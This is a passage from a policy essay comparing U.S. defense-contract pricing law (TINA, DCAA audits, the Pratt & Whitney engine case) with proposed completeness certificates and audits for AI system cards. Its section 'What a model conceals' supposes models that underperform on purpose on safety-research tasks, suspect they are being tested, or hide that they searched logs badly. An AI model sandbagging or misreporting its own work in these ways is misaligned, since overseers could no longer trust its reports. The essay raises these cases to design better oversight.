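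This problem is smaller in procurement. A missile manufacturer has to buy parts and pay workers, which creates records of its costs whether it wants them or not. An AI developer, however, can sell a model without finding out whether the model helps people make a toxin. Commercial testing provides some of the missing information, but not all of it. Customers want to know how well a model writes code, and that skill also bears on hacking.

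TINA also does little to make a company find things out. The *Aerojet* majority's warning against postponing bids concerned only a hypothetical. Singer had to finish a quick calculation from numbers it already had, but Hartman cites a Litton case in which the Board excused the company from an analysis that would have taken an inordinate amount of time. A safety test that needs biologists and several weeks of work looks more like Litton's analysis than Singer's calculation.

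The certificate would therefore have to cover a minimum set of tests chosen by someone other than the developer. These might cover help with weapons, hacking, and attempts to evade human control, and would be run on the version being released, with safeguards on and off. A developer that skipped a required test couldn't sign. Developers would also have to disclose the working hours and computing power spent on each test, because a company can satisfy almost any list by testing badly. Readers could then see, for example, if a developer had met the requirement for nerve agents with only two hours of half-hearted questions.

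Any fixed list of tests will go out of date, and developers will learn to train for it. So the certificate should also list tests the developer did not run. To keep that list from being endless, the rules could limit it to three sources that seem manageable: the developer's own safety framework, its tests of the previous model, and written proposals from staff or outside testers that it turned down. If a developer tested its last model for the ability to fool monitors but didn't test the new one, readers would see the omission in a single line and could compare it with the previous model's card. The developer could add its reasons for skipping a test, but wouldn't have to certify them.

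This would not catch a danger that nobody had thought to test for. It might also lead managers to discourage written proposals, as they might discourage written warnings. Still, a company has much more to lose from a refusal it must publish than from one it can keep quiet. Without the minimum and the list, it would probably be better to have no certificate at all.

### What a model conceals

In all the pricing rulings, someone knew the missing fact or a document recorded it. Ford's analyst knew what his review concluded, even though McDonnell didn't. If a model performs below its real ability on a test, there may be no such person or document. The log accurately records a low score, everyone at the company believes the score reflects the model's ability, and the certificate is true.

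Suppose a model completes fewer coding tasks when they are labeled safety research than when the same tasks are labeled product development, and never mentions that it is doing worse work. Or suppose it often writes in its reasoning that someone may be testing it.

A developer can certify what it has observed and counted, such as how often a model mentions being tested or how much its scores differ between two descriptions of the same task. The developer can't certify what the model would have done if it had tried harder or had not suspected a test.

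The concealed fact is not reasonably available to the developer, although the developer arguably holds it in the numbers on its servers that determine the model's behavior. No one can yet read those numbers reliably enough to rule out a hidden ability. If researchers develop a dependable method, using it should become part of the required minimum.

If a developer asks AI agents to search its logs for undisclosed safety problems, the agents may also conceal that they searched badly. Staff could check for this by planting known bad results in the logs and counting how many the agents report. That count would belong in the disclosure too, though agents that recognised the planted results could report those and still miss the real ones.

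## Audits: who checks, how long it takes and what it costs

A company can search its files badly before it signs a certificate, but in procurement the government can have auditors repeat the search. When a contractor has submitted certified data, a standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets auditors examine all its records of the proposal, negotiations, pricing and work, usually until three years after the final payment. SB 53 includes no equivalent right to audit.

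### The steps of an audit

DCAA, the defense department's contract auditor, audits companies' compliance with TINA. A contracting officer can request an audit, or DCAA can start one itself, which it typically does when it sees a high risk that a company is charging costs wrongly (DCAA, *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities*, 2025).

Suppose the auditors select a $40 million radar contract. They first establish a baseline, made up of the negotiated price and all the data the contractor disclosed before the two sides agreed on it. The baseline includes 200 motors at $9,000 each. The auditors then search purchase orders, suppliers' letters and labor records for facts the contractor held on the as-of date but never handed over. The prices the contractor later paid are a useful lead. If it bought the motors for $7,500 each, the auditors look for the supplier's quote and check whether it arrived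 before the price agreement.

The auditors then recommend a price adjustment. A difference of $1,500 per motor on 200 motors comes to $300,000, and if the contractor added 10 percent for overhead and then 10 percent for profit, the total is $363,000. The contractor can contest the finding. DCAA only advises, and the contracting officer decides how much to claim. In the decisions DCAA recorded in fiscal 2024, contracting officers upheld about 49 percent of the dollar amount questioned by its audits of all types, although that figure includes some estimates. The department's contract management agency has since created a pilot team to support contracting officers and auditors in defective-pricing disputes, according to Crowell & Moring's *Trick or Treat*.

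### What the audits cost

DCAA had 3,469 auditors in fiscal 2024. It reports their work in four categories.

| Audit category | Reports | Average days | Cost | Reported savings per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed prices and rates, mostly before the contract | 649 | 96 | $170 million | $11.70 |
| Costs already incurred | 530 | 204 | $241 million | $3.50 |
| Business systems, accounting standards and TINA | 515 | 291 | $177 million | $11.30 |
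| Claims and terminated contracts | 771 | 175 | $121 million | $2.00 |

TINA audits belong to the third category, which also covers audits of contractors' business systems and of their compliance with the Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how companies allocate costs to government contracts. The 515 reports include all of these types, and the published figures don't separate them, so the number of TINA audits may be much lower. *2026 changes in procurement policies leave defense contractors dealing with government symptoms*, a commentary by the consultancy Redstone GCI, says DCAA has been doing relatively few TINA audits.

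The savings figures call for even more caution. Of the $2.0 billion that DCAA credits to this category, $1.7 billion is its own estimate of the value of audits of business systems and accounting standards. The remaining $300 million or so is less than $2 for each dollar spent. That ratio probably understates the return on the whole category, because the costs include the audits behind the $1.7 billion estimate. But the reported return of $11.30 per dollar is not evidence that TINA audits pay for themselves many times over.

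The average report must have cost less than about $344,000, which is the cost divided by the number of reports, because the same auditors also produced 3,490 shorter memos. The 291 days cover only the period up to the report. The contracting officer's decision and any lawsuit come later, which is partly why the Army's demand reached Alloy Surfaces almost eight years after the price agreement.

DCAA's fiscal 2025 report, published in April 2026, has similar totals. Reynolds's *DCAA Annual Report to Congress* lists 2,480 audit reports, up from 2,465 the year before, and $5.3 billion in savings, up from $5.1 billion. Audits of proposed prices returned $16.20 per dollar spent, and audits of costs already incurred returned $1.80. The agency also replaced its regional offices with directorates for air, land and sea.

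DCAA believes its audits also deter overcharging. It points to the $4.2 billion that contractors voluntarily removed from 1,229 cost submissions in fiscal 2024. That total combines costs removed because contractors expected an audit with costs removed after an auditor had questioned them, so it doesn't show how much overcharging was deterred rather than detected.

### Missing baselines

To show that a contractor withheld a fact, an auditor needs a record of what the contractor disclosed, and the government often fails to keep one. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Effectiveness in Negotiating Fair and Reasonable Prices* (2025) examined 11 large contract actions for military aid to Ukraine, worth $5.6 billion. In six of them, officials had not kept all the certified data they were required to. For one of the six, officials couldn't identify the documents they had used to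 analyze $633.1 million in costs.

The officials' explanations included staff turnover, data lost in a move between computer systems, and having viewed the data directly on the contractor's system. The Inspector General concluded that $847.6 million lacked support, but the government didn't necessarily overpay by that much. The investigators chose the 11 actions by hand from 2,974, so six out of 11 is a poor estimate of how common the problem is.

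An AI auditor would have an easier start, because anyone can save a dated copy of a public system card. Confidential material is more of a worry, because if a regulator's staff only view a biological-weapons result on a developer's screen, nobody can later prove which version they saw. They should leave with a sealed copy of the file, or at least its cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

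### The retreat from certified data

Congress and the defense department have been narrowing the duty that these audits enforce. Contracts signed after June 30, 2026 need certified data only above $10 million, up from $2.5 million, an increase that Redstone GCI calls largely symbolic. Older contracts keep the lower threshold, and even new modifications to them can require a certificate at $2.5 million. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, points out that the two thresholds will therefore coexist for years.

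A second change in the same law, which may matter more, exempts "nontraditional" defense contractors from submitting certified data, however large the contract. Haynes Boone's *Warfighting Procurement Authorization* (2025) explains that the term covers companies that have had no contract fully subject to the Cost Accounting Standards for at least a year, including all small businesses. Officials can waive the exemption in writing, and it doesn't apply to civilian agencies. The law firm expects certified data to become a concern mainly for a core group of large defense contractors.

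The department has also tried asking for less data on very large contracts. In July 2025 it approved a "TINA Lite" pilot for critical munitions contracts above $50 million (Bertuca, 2025, *DOD approves critical munitions for streamlined pricing pilot program*). A year later it issued a guide to help officials plan such purchases. Edwards (2026), in *DOW Releases TINA Lite Policy & Implementation Guide*, described the guide as a preview ahead of formal rules.

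Reformers argue that certification takes time and money and deters good suppliers. Federal regulators acknowledged the time and expense in their 2010 rule, and an archived government pricing guide, *Chapter Introduction*, told officials not to demand the data unnecessarily. According to Inside Government Contracts' *FY26 NDAA aims to raise the dollar thresholds for the applicability* (2025), many companies limit their business with the government to avoid these requirements. JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* adds that exempt companies face less risk of audits and fraud suits over "accounting technicalities rather than performance".

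Toh and Gledhill reply that contractors already track most of these costs in the ordinary course of business and can bill the government for complying. They blame some of the delays on contractors that are slow to hand over data or refuse to. They also worry about companies staying under the threshold. Between January 2017 and June 2019, 95 percent of the military contracts held by TransDigm, a spare-parts supplier, fell below it. The department's inspector general found that the high threshold and other loopholes had allowed the company to earn $20.8 million in excess profit. Toh and Gledhill want the threshold cut to $750,000.

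Few reliable figures exist for what certification costs contractors, which weakens the reformers' case. The critics' case also has a gap, because a spare-parts supplier will have many small contracts even if it isn't trying to avoid certification. Raising the threshold seems defensible, since an agency that audits few contracts should concentrate on large ones. Exempting a company because it is new to defense work is harder to justify, because a newcomer can be a sole supplier, and then the government knows even less about its costs.

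Two memos from Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, show that the department is still undecided. In the first, the Department of War's *Supplier Cost and Pricing Transparency* (2026), issued on August 18 under the department's new name, Feinberg told officials to obtain actual cost information for purchases of $10 million or more, whether or not the data needed certification. He also proposed software that would pull the figures directly from contractors' financial systems. Miller (2026), in *Three Initiatives Causing Industry New Concerns About DoD Acquisition Reforms*, found that many contractors doubted that the department still wanted to make defense work more attractive.

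The second memo, dated September 14, directed the department to rely first on the independent audits that companies already undergo, and to conduct its own only for high-risk work where no alternative exists. *Pentagon Memo Seeks to Eliminate Industrial Base Barriers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memo would also replace the Cost Accounting Standards with ordinary business accounting. In return, companies would share their existing cost and pricing information on request. In Federal News Network's *DoD moves to replace government-unique accounting standards with GAAP* (2026), procurement specialist David Berteau warned of "a long journey" before the memo affects contracts.

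The memos conflict less than they seem to. Together they would give the government more data with less assurance that the data are complete. An ordinary financial audit tests whether a company's accounts are fair overall, so the auditors have no reason to look for a supplier's quote that the negotiators never saw. The equivalent in AI would be accepting a developer's outside certification for data security as evidence that its system card omits nothing.

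A live feed of a developer's test logs would help auditors, but like Keller's two carloads of records, it would shift the work of finding the important result from the company to the reader. TransDigm's record also shows the risk of thresholds. If only a "major" release needs a certificate, a developer can ship a large change as several small ones, so the rules should apply to the total change since the last certificate.

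### Who could audit an AI developer

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute both have staff who test frontier models, and have worked mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. Such agreements are a reasonable basis for testing but a poor one for an audit, because a company with something to hide can decline or offer limited access. CAISI would need a statutory right to see the files. The UK institute would also struggle to obtain records that an American company keeps in the US.

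Both also have a conflict of interest. If their staff test a model before release and give the developer an alarming result, a later audit would have to establish whether the developer disclosed that result and whether the staff had passed it on clearly. A separate audit office inside the same body could handle this if it didn't report to the head of testing.

Private auditors of the kind that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes could supply more people, but there is a danger that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. DCAA avoids this in some audits of costs already incurred by hiring independent accounting firms itself. It gave them 121 such audits in fiscal 2024. But GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025) found that DCAA had largely cleared its old backlog by the end of fiscal 2018, before it used these firms. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO DCAA built a valuable bench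 of independent public accountants now what* (2025) attributes this mainly to DCAA's decision to begin choosing audits by risk, which reduced the number it had to do.

A small public office would probably work best. It would select the releases to audit, assign private firms to some of them and pay the firms from a levy on developers. Developers would have no say in which firm audited them. METR and similar groups could take part, though they might have to choose between auditing a company and relying on its goodwill for access to its next model.

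### What the auditors would need to see

The auditors would start with the system card, the certificate and the developer's own list of tests. They would then need a record that the card's writers didn't produce. The best candidate is the log in which the company's computing system records each job. Even if a team leaves a bad result out of its report, the log should show when the test ran and on which version of the model. If the log shows 14 runs of a hacking test and the disclosed records account for 11, the auditors can ask for the other three.

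They would also need the transcripts and scores from those runs, the written warnings and management decisions that the certificate covers, and the developer's record of its sweep. The files would have to include results from outside testers and the dates they arrived.

Finally, the developer would have to keep the released model and every version whose results it relied on, so that auditors could repeat a test with safeguards on and off. Like the cheap motor in the radar contract, a much higher score on the repeated test would give auditors a reason to look for an earlier result. It would not prove that the developer had one, since methods for drawing out a model's abilities improve. The investigators who went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack couldn't query the model involved, so an audit law should explicitly give auditors the right to do so. Five years would be a sensible period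 for keeping everything, because SB 53 already requires developers to keep unredacted documents for that long.

Nobody could read all the transcripts unaided. The auditors would need AI models, preferably from a different developer, to search them, and would have to check a sample by hand.

### Protecting secrets and dangerous details

Developers will object that auditors could leak trade secrets, and a stolen copy of a model would be far more damaging than a leaked price list. DCAA handles sensitive records partly by working on site, with about 130 of its 220 offices on contractors' premises. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's machines, under its security rules, and take away notes and hashes but never the model. They should also agree not to work for a competitor for a year or two afterwards.

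Auditors who work on site can become too comfortable with a company or stop noticing things. Singer's plant auditor, for example, never connected the falling labor figures with the company's proposals. Rotating the staff every few years would help with the first problem, while the second requires a written list of what to compare with what.

Fewer people should see hazardous results. DCAA has a separate unit for classified work, with about 475 employees for 600 contractors, and an AI audit office could have a few cleared specialists in biology and cyberattacks. The office might report publicly that a developer had omitted a significant test of biological-weapons assistance and had since revised its conclusion. Only cleared officials would see the test's questions and answers. The developer shouldn't decide alone which results count as hazardous, because it could then hide an embarrassing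 result by calling it hazardous.

### Random and triggered audits

DCAA mixes the two methods when it audits costs already incurred, auditing the high-risk submissions and a sample of the low-risk ones. A triggered audit starts from a reason for suspicion, such as an incident after release, an outside test that contradicts the card or a whistleblower's complaint. It should find more defects per audit than a random one. But a well-hidden omission raises no suspicion, so a system that used only triggers would mostly catch clumsy or unlucky developers. It would also be unfair to companies that report incidents, since each report would invite an audit.

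Random audits solve both problems, but auditors would spend much of their time on honest developers. If auditors picked a quarter of all releases at random, a company that hid something in each of four releases would have a 68 percent chance of at least one audit. If an audit found the hidden fact only half the time, the company's chance of being caught would drop to 41 percent. That could still deter a company if the penalty were serious. Random selection would also let auditors estimate how many cards are defective, which the Inspector General could not do from hand-picked contracts.

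### A rough staffing estimate

Assume ten developers each make four releases a year that need a certificate. Each release gets a short check, ideally before it comes out, in which two people spend two weeks comparing the list of tests with the computing log. A quarter of the releases, chosen at random, also get a full audit, in which six people work for ten weeks. Five releases a year get a triggered audit, which takes 50% more work than a random one because somebody is probably disputing the facts.

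| Work | Number a year | Person-weeks each | Total person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short checks | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Random audits | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Triggered audits | 5 | 90 | 450 |
| All work | | | 1,210 |

If each auditor has 40 productive weeks a year, this takes about 30 people. Adding a third for managers, lawyers and security staff brings the office to 40. At $400,000 per person, roughly twice what DCAA spends per auditor, the office would cost $16 million a year, or $400,000 per release. That excludes the computing needed to repeat tests and the developers' own staff time. Unlike a defense contractor, a developer couldn't bill the government for complying.

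DCAA's figures allow a rough check of the estimate. Its mixed category used a quarter of the agency's audit hours, or about 870 auditors' time, and produced 515 reports. That is 1.7 auditor-years per report, or slightly less after allowing for the memos. At that rate the 15 full audits would need about 25 auditor-years, and the estimate allows 26. The match is partly luck, because reading test logs is different work from reading invoices.

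The estimate depends most on what counts as a release. If updates counted too, so that each developer needed 12 certificates a year, the same audit rates and still only five triggered audits would require about 90 people and $36 million. That is still small compared with the cost of developing frontier models. Hiring may be harder than funding, because developers want to employ the same people who can tell a broken test from an alarming result.

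## What the government must prove, and how the cases came out

If an auditor finds a cheaper quote in a contractor's files and the contractor contests the finding, the government can't recover money without proving that the quote was cost or pricing data, that the contractor didn't meaningfully disclose it, and that the government relied on the defective data to its detriment. Relying to its detriment means agreeing to a higher price because of the defective data.

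Documents usually settle the first two points, because an auditor can compare what the contractor held with what it handed over. Reliance is harder to prove because it depends on what officials were thinking when they agreed to the price, and they are often not asked until more than a decade later. In 2006 the Air Force lost a claim of about $300 million on this point.

### The presumption that the price went up

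Judges give the government some help in proving reliance through a presumption that lawyers usually trace to the Court of Federal Claims' *Sylvania Electric Products, Inc. v. United States* (1973). Sylvania was selling the Air Force electronics for two special receiving sets. When the final talks began in September 1964, the two sides were about $3 million apart. Four days later they were still about $600,000 apart, so they split the difference and settled on $4,614,000.

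GAO later found that Sylvania had used wrong quantities for some parts and old quotes for others. For example, a supplier cut its price for rack hardware on September 15, and Sylvania placed an order at the new price three days later, but its negotiators never disclosed the lower price. The contracting officer reduced the contract price by $254,304.

Sylvania and the Air Force reached their price by splitting the difference, so it had no separate line for rack hardware, and nobody could show exactly how much the errors had added to it. If Sylvania had lowered its demand by $254,304 and the Air Force had kept its offer the same, the midpoint would have fallen by only half as much. The presumption avoids this problem. Once the government proves that a contractor withheld data, judges assume that officials used the contractor's figures and that the price rose by the full amount of the error,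 plus the overhead and profit on it. Sylvania did not rebut the presumption, and the court upheld a reduction of $239,914.

The contractor can rebut the presumption with evidence that officials did not rely on its data. If it succeeds, the government must prove with its own evidence that the omission raised the price. The burden of proof therefore stays with the government, and the presumption only spares it from having to prove reliance when the contractor fails to rebut it.

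### A sole supplier that wouldn't bargain

The Federal Circuit's *Universal Restoration, Inc. v. U.S.* (1986) shows how a contractor can rebut it. In May 1974, tiles began falling from the ceiling of the National War College in Washington. The government asked Universal, a small firm that specialised in historic buildings, to price an emergency repair. Universal quoted $65,000, including a 115 percent markup for overhead.

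Universal never accepted less than its standard markups, and it was the only firm available. The contracting officer did not try to bargain. The job grew over the next nine months until the price reached about $1.35 million, still at the original rates. One government audit found that Universal's actual overhead had stayed near 115 percent. Another, based on a single month, found that it had fallen, and the auditors recommended a price cut of $130,561.

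Universal had not disclosed its actual overhead, so the presumption applied, but the Federal Circuit ruled that Universal had rebutted it. If the firm would accept nothing less than its standard rates, an official who knew the actual overhead could have refused the contract but could not have negotiated a lower price.

Congress has since barred sole suppliers from using this argument, but it kept the reliance requirement. In 1986 a Defense Department official proposed a conclusive presumption that the government had relied on a contractor's data. As Clevenger recounted in *Wynne v. United Technologies Corporation* (2006), Congress rejected the idea and wrote into TINA that a contractor has a defense if the government did not rely on the defective data. A contractor can still avoid liability by showing that officials ignored its figures, but not by showing that they had no choice except to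 pay. That makes some sense if the only aim is to refund a loss, but it also makes a contractor's liability depend partly on how carefully officials did their jobs.

### The engine war

*Wynne* concerned the largest of these disputes. Pratt & Whitney, part of United Technologies, had for years been the only supplier of engines for the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. In 1982 the Air Force invited other companies to compete, and General Electric did. Pratt wanted to discourage the Air Force from splitting the orders. According to *United States v. United Technologies Corp* (Sutton, 2015), Pratt's estimate of its costs misstated its list of materials, its inflation forecasts and the discounts it expected from suppliers.

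The Air Force noticed problems in Pratt's August 1983 proposal. Pratt replied that it had fixed them, and in December it submitted a "best and final offer," falsely certifying that the prices reflected its best estimates or actual costs.

The scheme failed. In the first year the Air Force ordered 120 engines from General Electric and only 40 from Pratt. In each of the next five years it asked both companies to improve their offers. Pratt's discounts on engines and warranties totaled $63 million to $115 million a year, although in some years it also reduced warranty coverage. By the final year Pratt was winning nearly two-thirds of the orders.

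Air Force auditors first suspected the false figures in 1989, and the Air Force closed its investigation in 1995. A Justice Department auditor reexamined the matter in 1997, and the government brought its TINA claim in 1998.

The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals ruled in February 2004 that Pratt had supplied defective data and that the Air Force had relied on it. But the government recovered nothing, because Pratt's mistakes had lowered the price more than they had raised it. On reconsideration in January 2005, the Board decided that its finding on reliance was also wrong. Auditors had examined the August proposal, but the Air Force had accepted the December offer. The Board found no evidence that any government employee had reviewed the December data before the award, and was "hard pressed to understand" how the Air Force could have relied on it.

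For the later years, the contracting officer's memos counted against the government. In each one, the officer justified Pratt's prices by "a market test between the competitors" rather than by Pratt's cost data. At the hearing, Air Force officials testified that they had relied on the data being current, accurate and complete. The Board thought this testimony was too vague to outweigh the written record, especially since it came about 17 years after the events.

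The Air Force argued on appeal that it didn't need to prove reliance, because Pratt had used the defective data to calculate its prices. Clevenger disagreed, because a price can contain an error that didn't influence the buyer's decision to accept it. Reliance can be indirect, though. In an earlier case involving Lockheed, it was enough that the Air Force had relied on its own audit, which had drawn on defective records. The Air Force might have done better against Pratt if it could have linked its audit of the August proposal to its acceptance of the December offer.

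The outcome for the later years fits the purpose of TINA, which Congress meant for purchases without real competition. The outcome for the first year is harder to accept. Pratt had supplied false figures after the Air Force caught it once, and it avoided a TINA refund because the Air Force's staff hadn't read the second set.

### The fraud case

In 1999 the government had also sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes knowingly false claims for federal money. This second case covered Pratt's assurances that it had corrected its proposal and used the latest data. TINA did not cover those assurances because they described how Pratt had reached its prices, so they were not cost or pricing data.

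The parties spent five years on document discovery and took more than 150 depositions before a ten-week trial in 2004, according to Bartlit Beck, the law firm that defended the company. In 2008 the trial judge, Thomas Rose, imposed $7.09 million in penalties on Pratt for breaking the Act. He also found that the false statements had caused no damages, which shows that the penalties did not depend on proof of a loss.

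An appeals court upheld the penalties but sent the question of damages back, and in 2013 Rose awarded the government another $657 million. That award rested on calculations by the Justice Department's auditor, who assumed that every dollar of overstated cost added a dollar to the price. Sutton and two colleagues reversed the award in 2015. They held that Pratt had rebutted any such presumption by showing that competition had set the prices, and that the damages calculation should have started from what General Electric had charged for comparable engines.

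The government then dropped its theory of damages and sought Pratt's wrongful profits from the first year. With interest and the earlier penalties, this came to $85.6 million. But Pratt had later cut the price of the first-year engines as part of other deals. Rose (2016), in *United States v. United Technologies Corp*, compared these cuts to a car dealer's paying off a customer's old loan to sell a new car, which doesn't really make the old car cheaper. He credited the cuts to Pratt anyway because of the appeals court's rulings, and this reduced the wrongful profits from $23.8 million to $1.2 million.

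The final bill, including penalties and interest, was about $11.1 million. Archer's headline, *US Wins $11M In 3rd Try At UTC Engine Price Dispute* (2016), presented this as a government victory, while the defense firm Bartlit Beck called it a very favorable result for its client. The firm's description seems more accurate, since the government had once won more than $650 million. The government didn't appeal, and the dispute ended more than 32 years after Pratt's offer.

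### The wider record

The table lists seven leading cases in order of their final rulings. The amounts exclude interest, and the United Technologies row covers only the TINA claim.

| Case | Year of price or offer | Final ruling | Amount in dispute | Government recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sylvania | 1964 | 1973 | $254,304 | $239,914 |
| Singer | 1968 | 1978 | $227,755 | $227,755 |
| Universal Restoration | 1974 | 1986 | $130,561 | Nothing |
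| Aerojet | 1990 | 2002 | $483,813 | $483,813 |
| McDonnell Aircraft | 1988 | 2003 | $4.5 million | $1,214,500 |
| United Technologies | 1983 | 2006 | About $300 million | Nothing |
| Alloy Surfaces | 2006 | 2020 | $15.9 million | Nothing |

The government won four of the seven cases, worth about $2.2 million in total, but lost the other three, worth about $316 million in total. The fastest case took more than eight years.

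These are cases that lawyers cite because they settled a point of law, so they don't show how often the government wins. There appears to be no published count of wins and losses since 1962, and no figure for the share of claims that settle. The rulings probably understate what the government recovers, because settlements can be much larger than the court victories in the table. The Justice Department's *L3 Technologies Inc. Agrees to Pay $62,000,000 to Resolve False Claims Act* describes a settlement over undisclosed cost data for military communications equipment, and the missile manufacturer Raytheon has paid far more. Both companies were accused of knowing misconduct, and companies have a strong reason to settle such claims because a court can triple the damages.

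Reliance was a problem for the government in all three cases it lost. In the Alloy case, Woodrow also found that the disputed cost sheets were not cost or pricing data, but the Army would have lost on reliance anyway. Two of the government's four victories didn't test reliance, because Aerojet never disputed it and McDonnell had given up every defense except one. In this small sample, the government last won a dispute over reliance in 1978.

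### Who relies on a system card?

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can take over a power station's control software. With its safeguards off, the model succeeds in six of ten attempts. The system card doesn't mention the test and rates the risk of cyberattacks as low. A year later, auditors find the result in the computing logs.

If the law required reliance, the regulator would have to find someone whose decision the omission changed. An electricity company bought access to the model, but it compared prices and speed and never opened the card. A state official downloaded the card and filed it. A security researcher read every page and would have wanted to see the missing result, but had no decision to make. None of them could give much better evidence of reliance than the Air Force officials who testified against Pratt.

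Even a reader who used the card might have been unable to act on the missing result. SB 53 gives California officials no power to refuse a release, so the developer could argue, as Universal did, that full disclosure would have made no practical difference.

In the engine case, the Air Force officials said they had trusted the data to be accurate, complete and current. Most people would use a completeness certificate the same way, as a reason not to look for what might be missing. If trusting the certificate doesn't count as relying on the facts behind it, the certificate would not protect the readers who need it most.

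TINA needs a reliance rule because its main remedy is a refund, and a buyer who would have paid the same price anyway has lost nothing. Correcting a system card is worth doing even if nobody has suffered a loss. But if the developer could also face a penalty, the law still needs a way to separate serious omissions from trivial ones.

### Materiality alone

The simplest substitute is to ask only whether the omitted fact was significant. The regulator would have to show that the developer held the power-station result on the as-of date, that it left the result out, and that a prudent evaluator would have considered it significant. Six successes out of ten would easily qualify. Nobody would have to establish who had read the card or what an official was thinking years earlier.

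Hindsight is the main danger. If criminals had since used the model to black out a city, almost any result about power stations would look significant, even a single success in 500 attempts that a sensible evaluator might have dismissed at the time. One remedy would be to give the card and the omitted result to several outside evaluators without telling them what happened after the release. If most of them said the result would not have changed their assessment much, the claim should fail.

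A materiality test alone also covers some harmless omissions. If METR had already published the same result, leaving it out of the card might not have misled anyone.

### A named recipient

Another option is to create a role like the contracting officer's. Each card would go to a named official, perhaps at CAISI or a state agency, who would have to make a decision, such as whether to ask for more tests or warn power station operators. The official would write a page or two at the time, recording the decision and the results it was based on.

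When this worked, a note might read, "The card reports no success against industrial control systems, so I have not alerted the electricity companies." The regulator could use that sentence to prove both reliance and its consequence without any testimony.

But the official might write that the card "appears satisfactory", or be too busy to reach the cyber section. The Air Force had a written record of its award to Pratt, but the person who wrote it could not recall reviewing any of the December cost data. Officials also lose records, as they did with some of the Ukraine contracts. If liability depended on the official's notes, a developer that hid a dangerous result could escape it because one official had taken poor notes. Developers would also learn which sections officials tended to skip.

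### A presumption the developer must rebut

A third approach would copy the rule from *Sylvania*. Once the regulator proved that the developer had omitted a significant result, a court would presume that the omission had influenced a decision, and the developer could try to show otherwise.

In the power-station example, the developer could probably rebut the presumption. It would produce the electricity company's purchasing file, which mentions only price and speed, and call the state official, who would admit to not having read the card. That evidence would be enough under *Wynne*, and the regulator would then have to prove its case without the presumption.

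The presumption would work better if the law limited the arguments that can rebut it. Congress has already done this for sole suppliers. An AI law could also bar developers from arguing that nobody read the card, that readers had no power to act, or that they would have bought the model anyway. The developer could still prove that the result was already public. It should have to persuade the court of this, not merely produce some evidence, because it is claiming the exception.

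The table applies the three basic versions to the power-station result, assuming that a named official exists in each case.

| What happened | Materiality alone | Official's record required | Presumption as in TINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official relied on the card in deciding not to warn power stations | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| The official filed the card unread | Liable | Not liable | Probably not liable |
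| An outside tester had published the result, and the official had read it | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |

The middle row matters most, because a hidden result is just as dangerous when the official is careless, and only materiality reliably covers that case. Materiality is weak in the last row, but a narrow defense for results that were already public would fix that. With that defense, materiality is almost the same rule as the limited presumption, and it is easier to explain.

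Naming an official to receive the cards would still be useful, because that official would have the job of reading each one and asking about its gaps. The official's notes could also help a court decide how serious an omission was. Hiding the power-station result would be a violation even if nobody read the card, but the developer would deserve a larger penalty if an official had decided not to warn anyone because of the card.

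## What an omission costs: repricing, penalties and whistleblower suits

Once the government has proved its case, the amount a contractor owes depends mostly on how much the omission raised the price and whether the contractor knew of it. An honest contractor repays the overcharge with interest, but the amount can be several times higher if the contractor was dishonest, and its managers may face prosecution.

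### Repricing a contract

Suppose a manufacturer is negotiating the price of a batch of military radios. Its purchasing office holds a supplier's quote for circuit boards that is $400,000 lower than the figure in its proposal, and it doesn't disclose the quote. As with the radar motors, the price reduction includes overhead and profit. At 20 percent for overhead and 10 percent for profit, it comes to:

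$400,000 × 1.20 × 1.10 = $528,000

The contractor might argue that officials had bargained its total price down by 5 percent, so the government never paid the full $400,000. DCAA (2025) tells auditors to disregard this argument unless the government's records show what the officials agreed to pay for the boards.

The contractor may also have made a mistake in the government's favor. Say its proposal used last year's wages and so understated labor by $150,000, or $198,000 with the same overhead and profit. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, it can offset this against the claim and owe only $330,000. To do so, it must certify that it believes it is entitled to the offset, and prove that it had the higher wage figures before the as-of date but didn't submit them. Both errors must come from the same price negotiation. An offset can reduce the government's claim to zero but can't produce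 a payment to the contractor.

The contractor loses the offset if it knew at the time that its labor figure was too low. Otherwise a company could deliberately put low figures in a proposal and use them to offset a later claim. According to DCAA, to block an offset on this ground, the government must show that someone at the company knew the true cost and knew that the certificate was wrong. The offset also fails if the government proves that the higher wages would not have raised the price.

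Letting one error offset another makes sense for money, but the practice should not carry over to AI disclosures. If a system card exaggerates a model's skill at chemistry and omits its skill at hacking, the exaggeration does not help a power company that needed to know about the hacking.

### From a refund to a prosecution

The table shows what could follow if the manufacturer had no offset. The interest figure uses an assumed rate of 7 percent for four years. In practice, the Treasury sets the rate, and interest runs from the date of each overpayment.

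| Consequence | When it applies | Cost in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Price reduction | The defective data raised the price | $528,000 |
| Interest | The government has already paid for goods it accepted | At least $147,000 |
| TINA penalty | The contractor knowingly submitted defective data | Another $528,000 |
| False Claims Act | The contractor knowingly made a false claim for payment | Up to $1,584,000, plus penalties |
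| Prosecution | The contractor intended to defraud the government | A fine, usually based on the loss |
| Exclusion | Officials decide to stop dealing with the contractor | Future federal contracts |

The amounts overlap because triple damages already include the original overcharge. The penalty in the third row comes from TINA itself, and the U.S. Code sets it equal to the overpayment.

"Knowingly" under the False Claims Act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a manager who refuses to look for newer quotes can be as liable as one who hides them.

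### Raytheon

In October 2024 Raytheon admitted to defrauding the government on two contracts. According to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024), the Army agreed in 2011 to pay about $680 million for four Patriot missile units for a foreign partner. Raytheon's quarterly estimates soon showed that the work was costing far less than planned. The negotiated profit was about 15 percent, but Raytheon was recording nearly 25 percent by mid-2012 and almost 32 percent by early 2013.

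Meanwhile the company was negotiating the price of three more units. Its staff suggested basing the price on the old proposal, saying this would be more efficient, but didn't mention the savings. They also asked the Army to waive the certificate. The Army refused, and a contracts manager falsely certified the old figures as of October 12, 2012.

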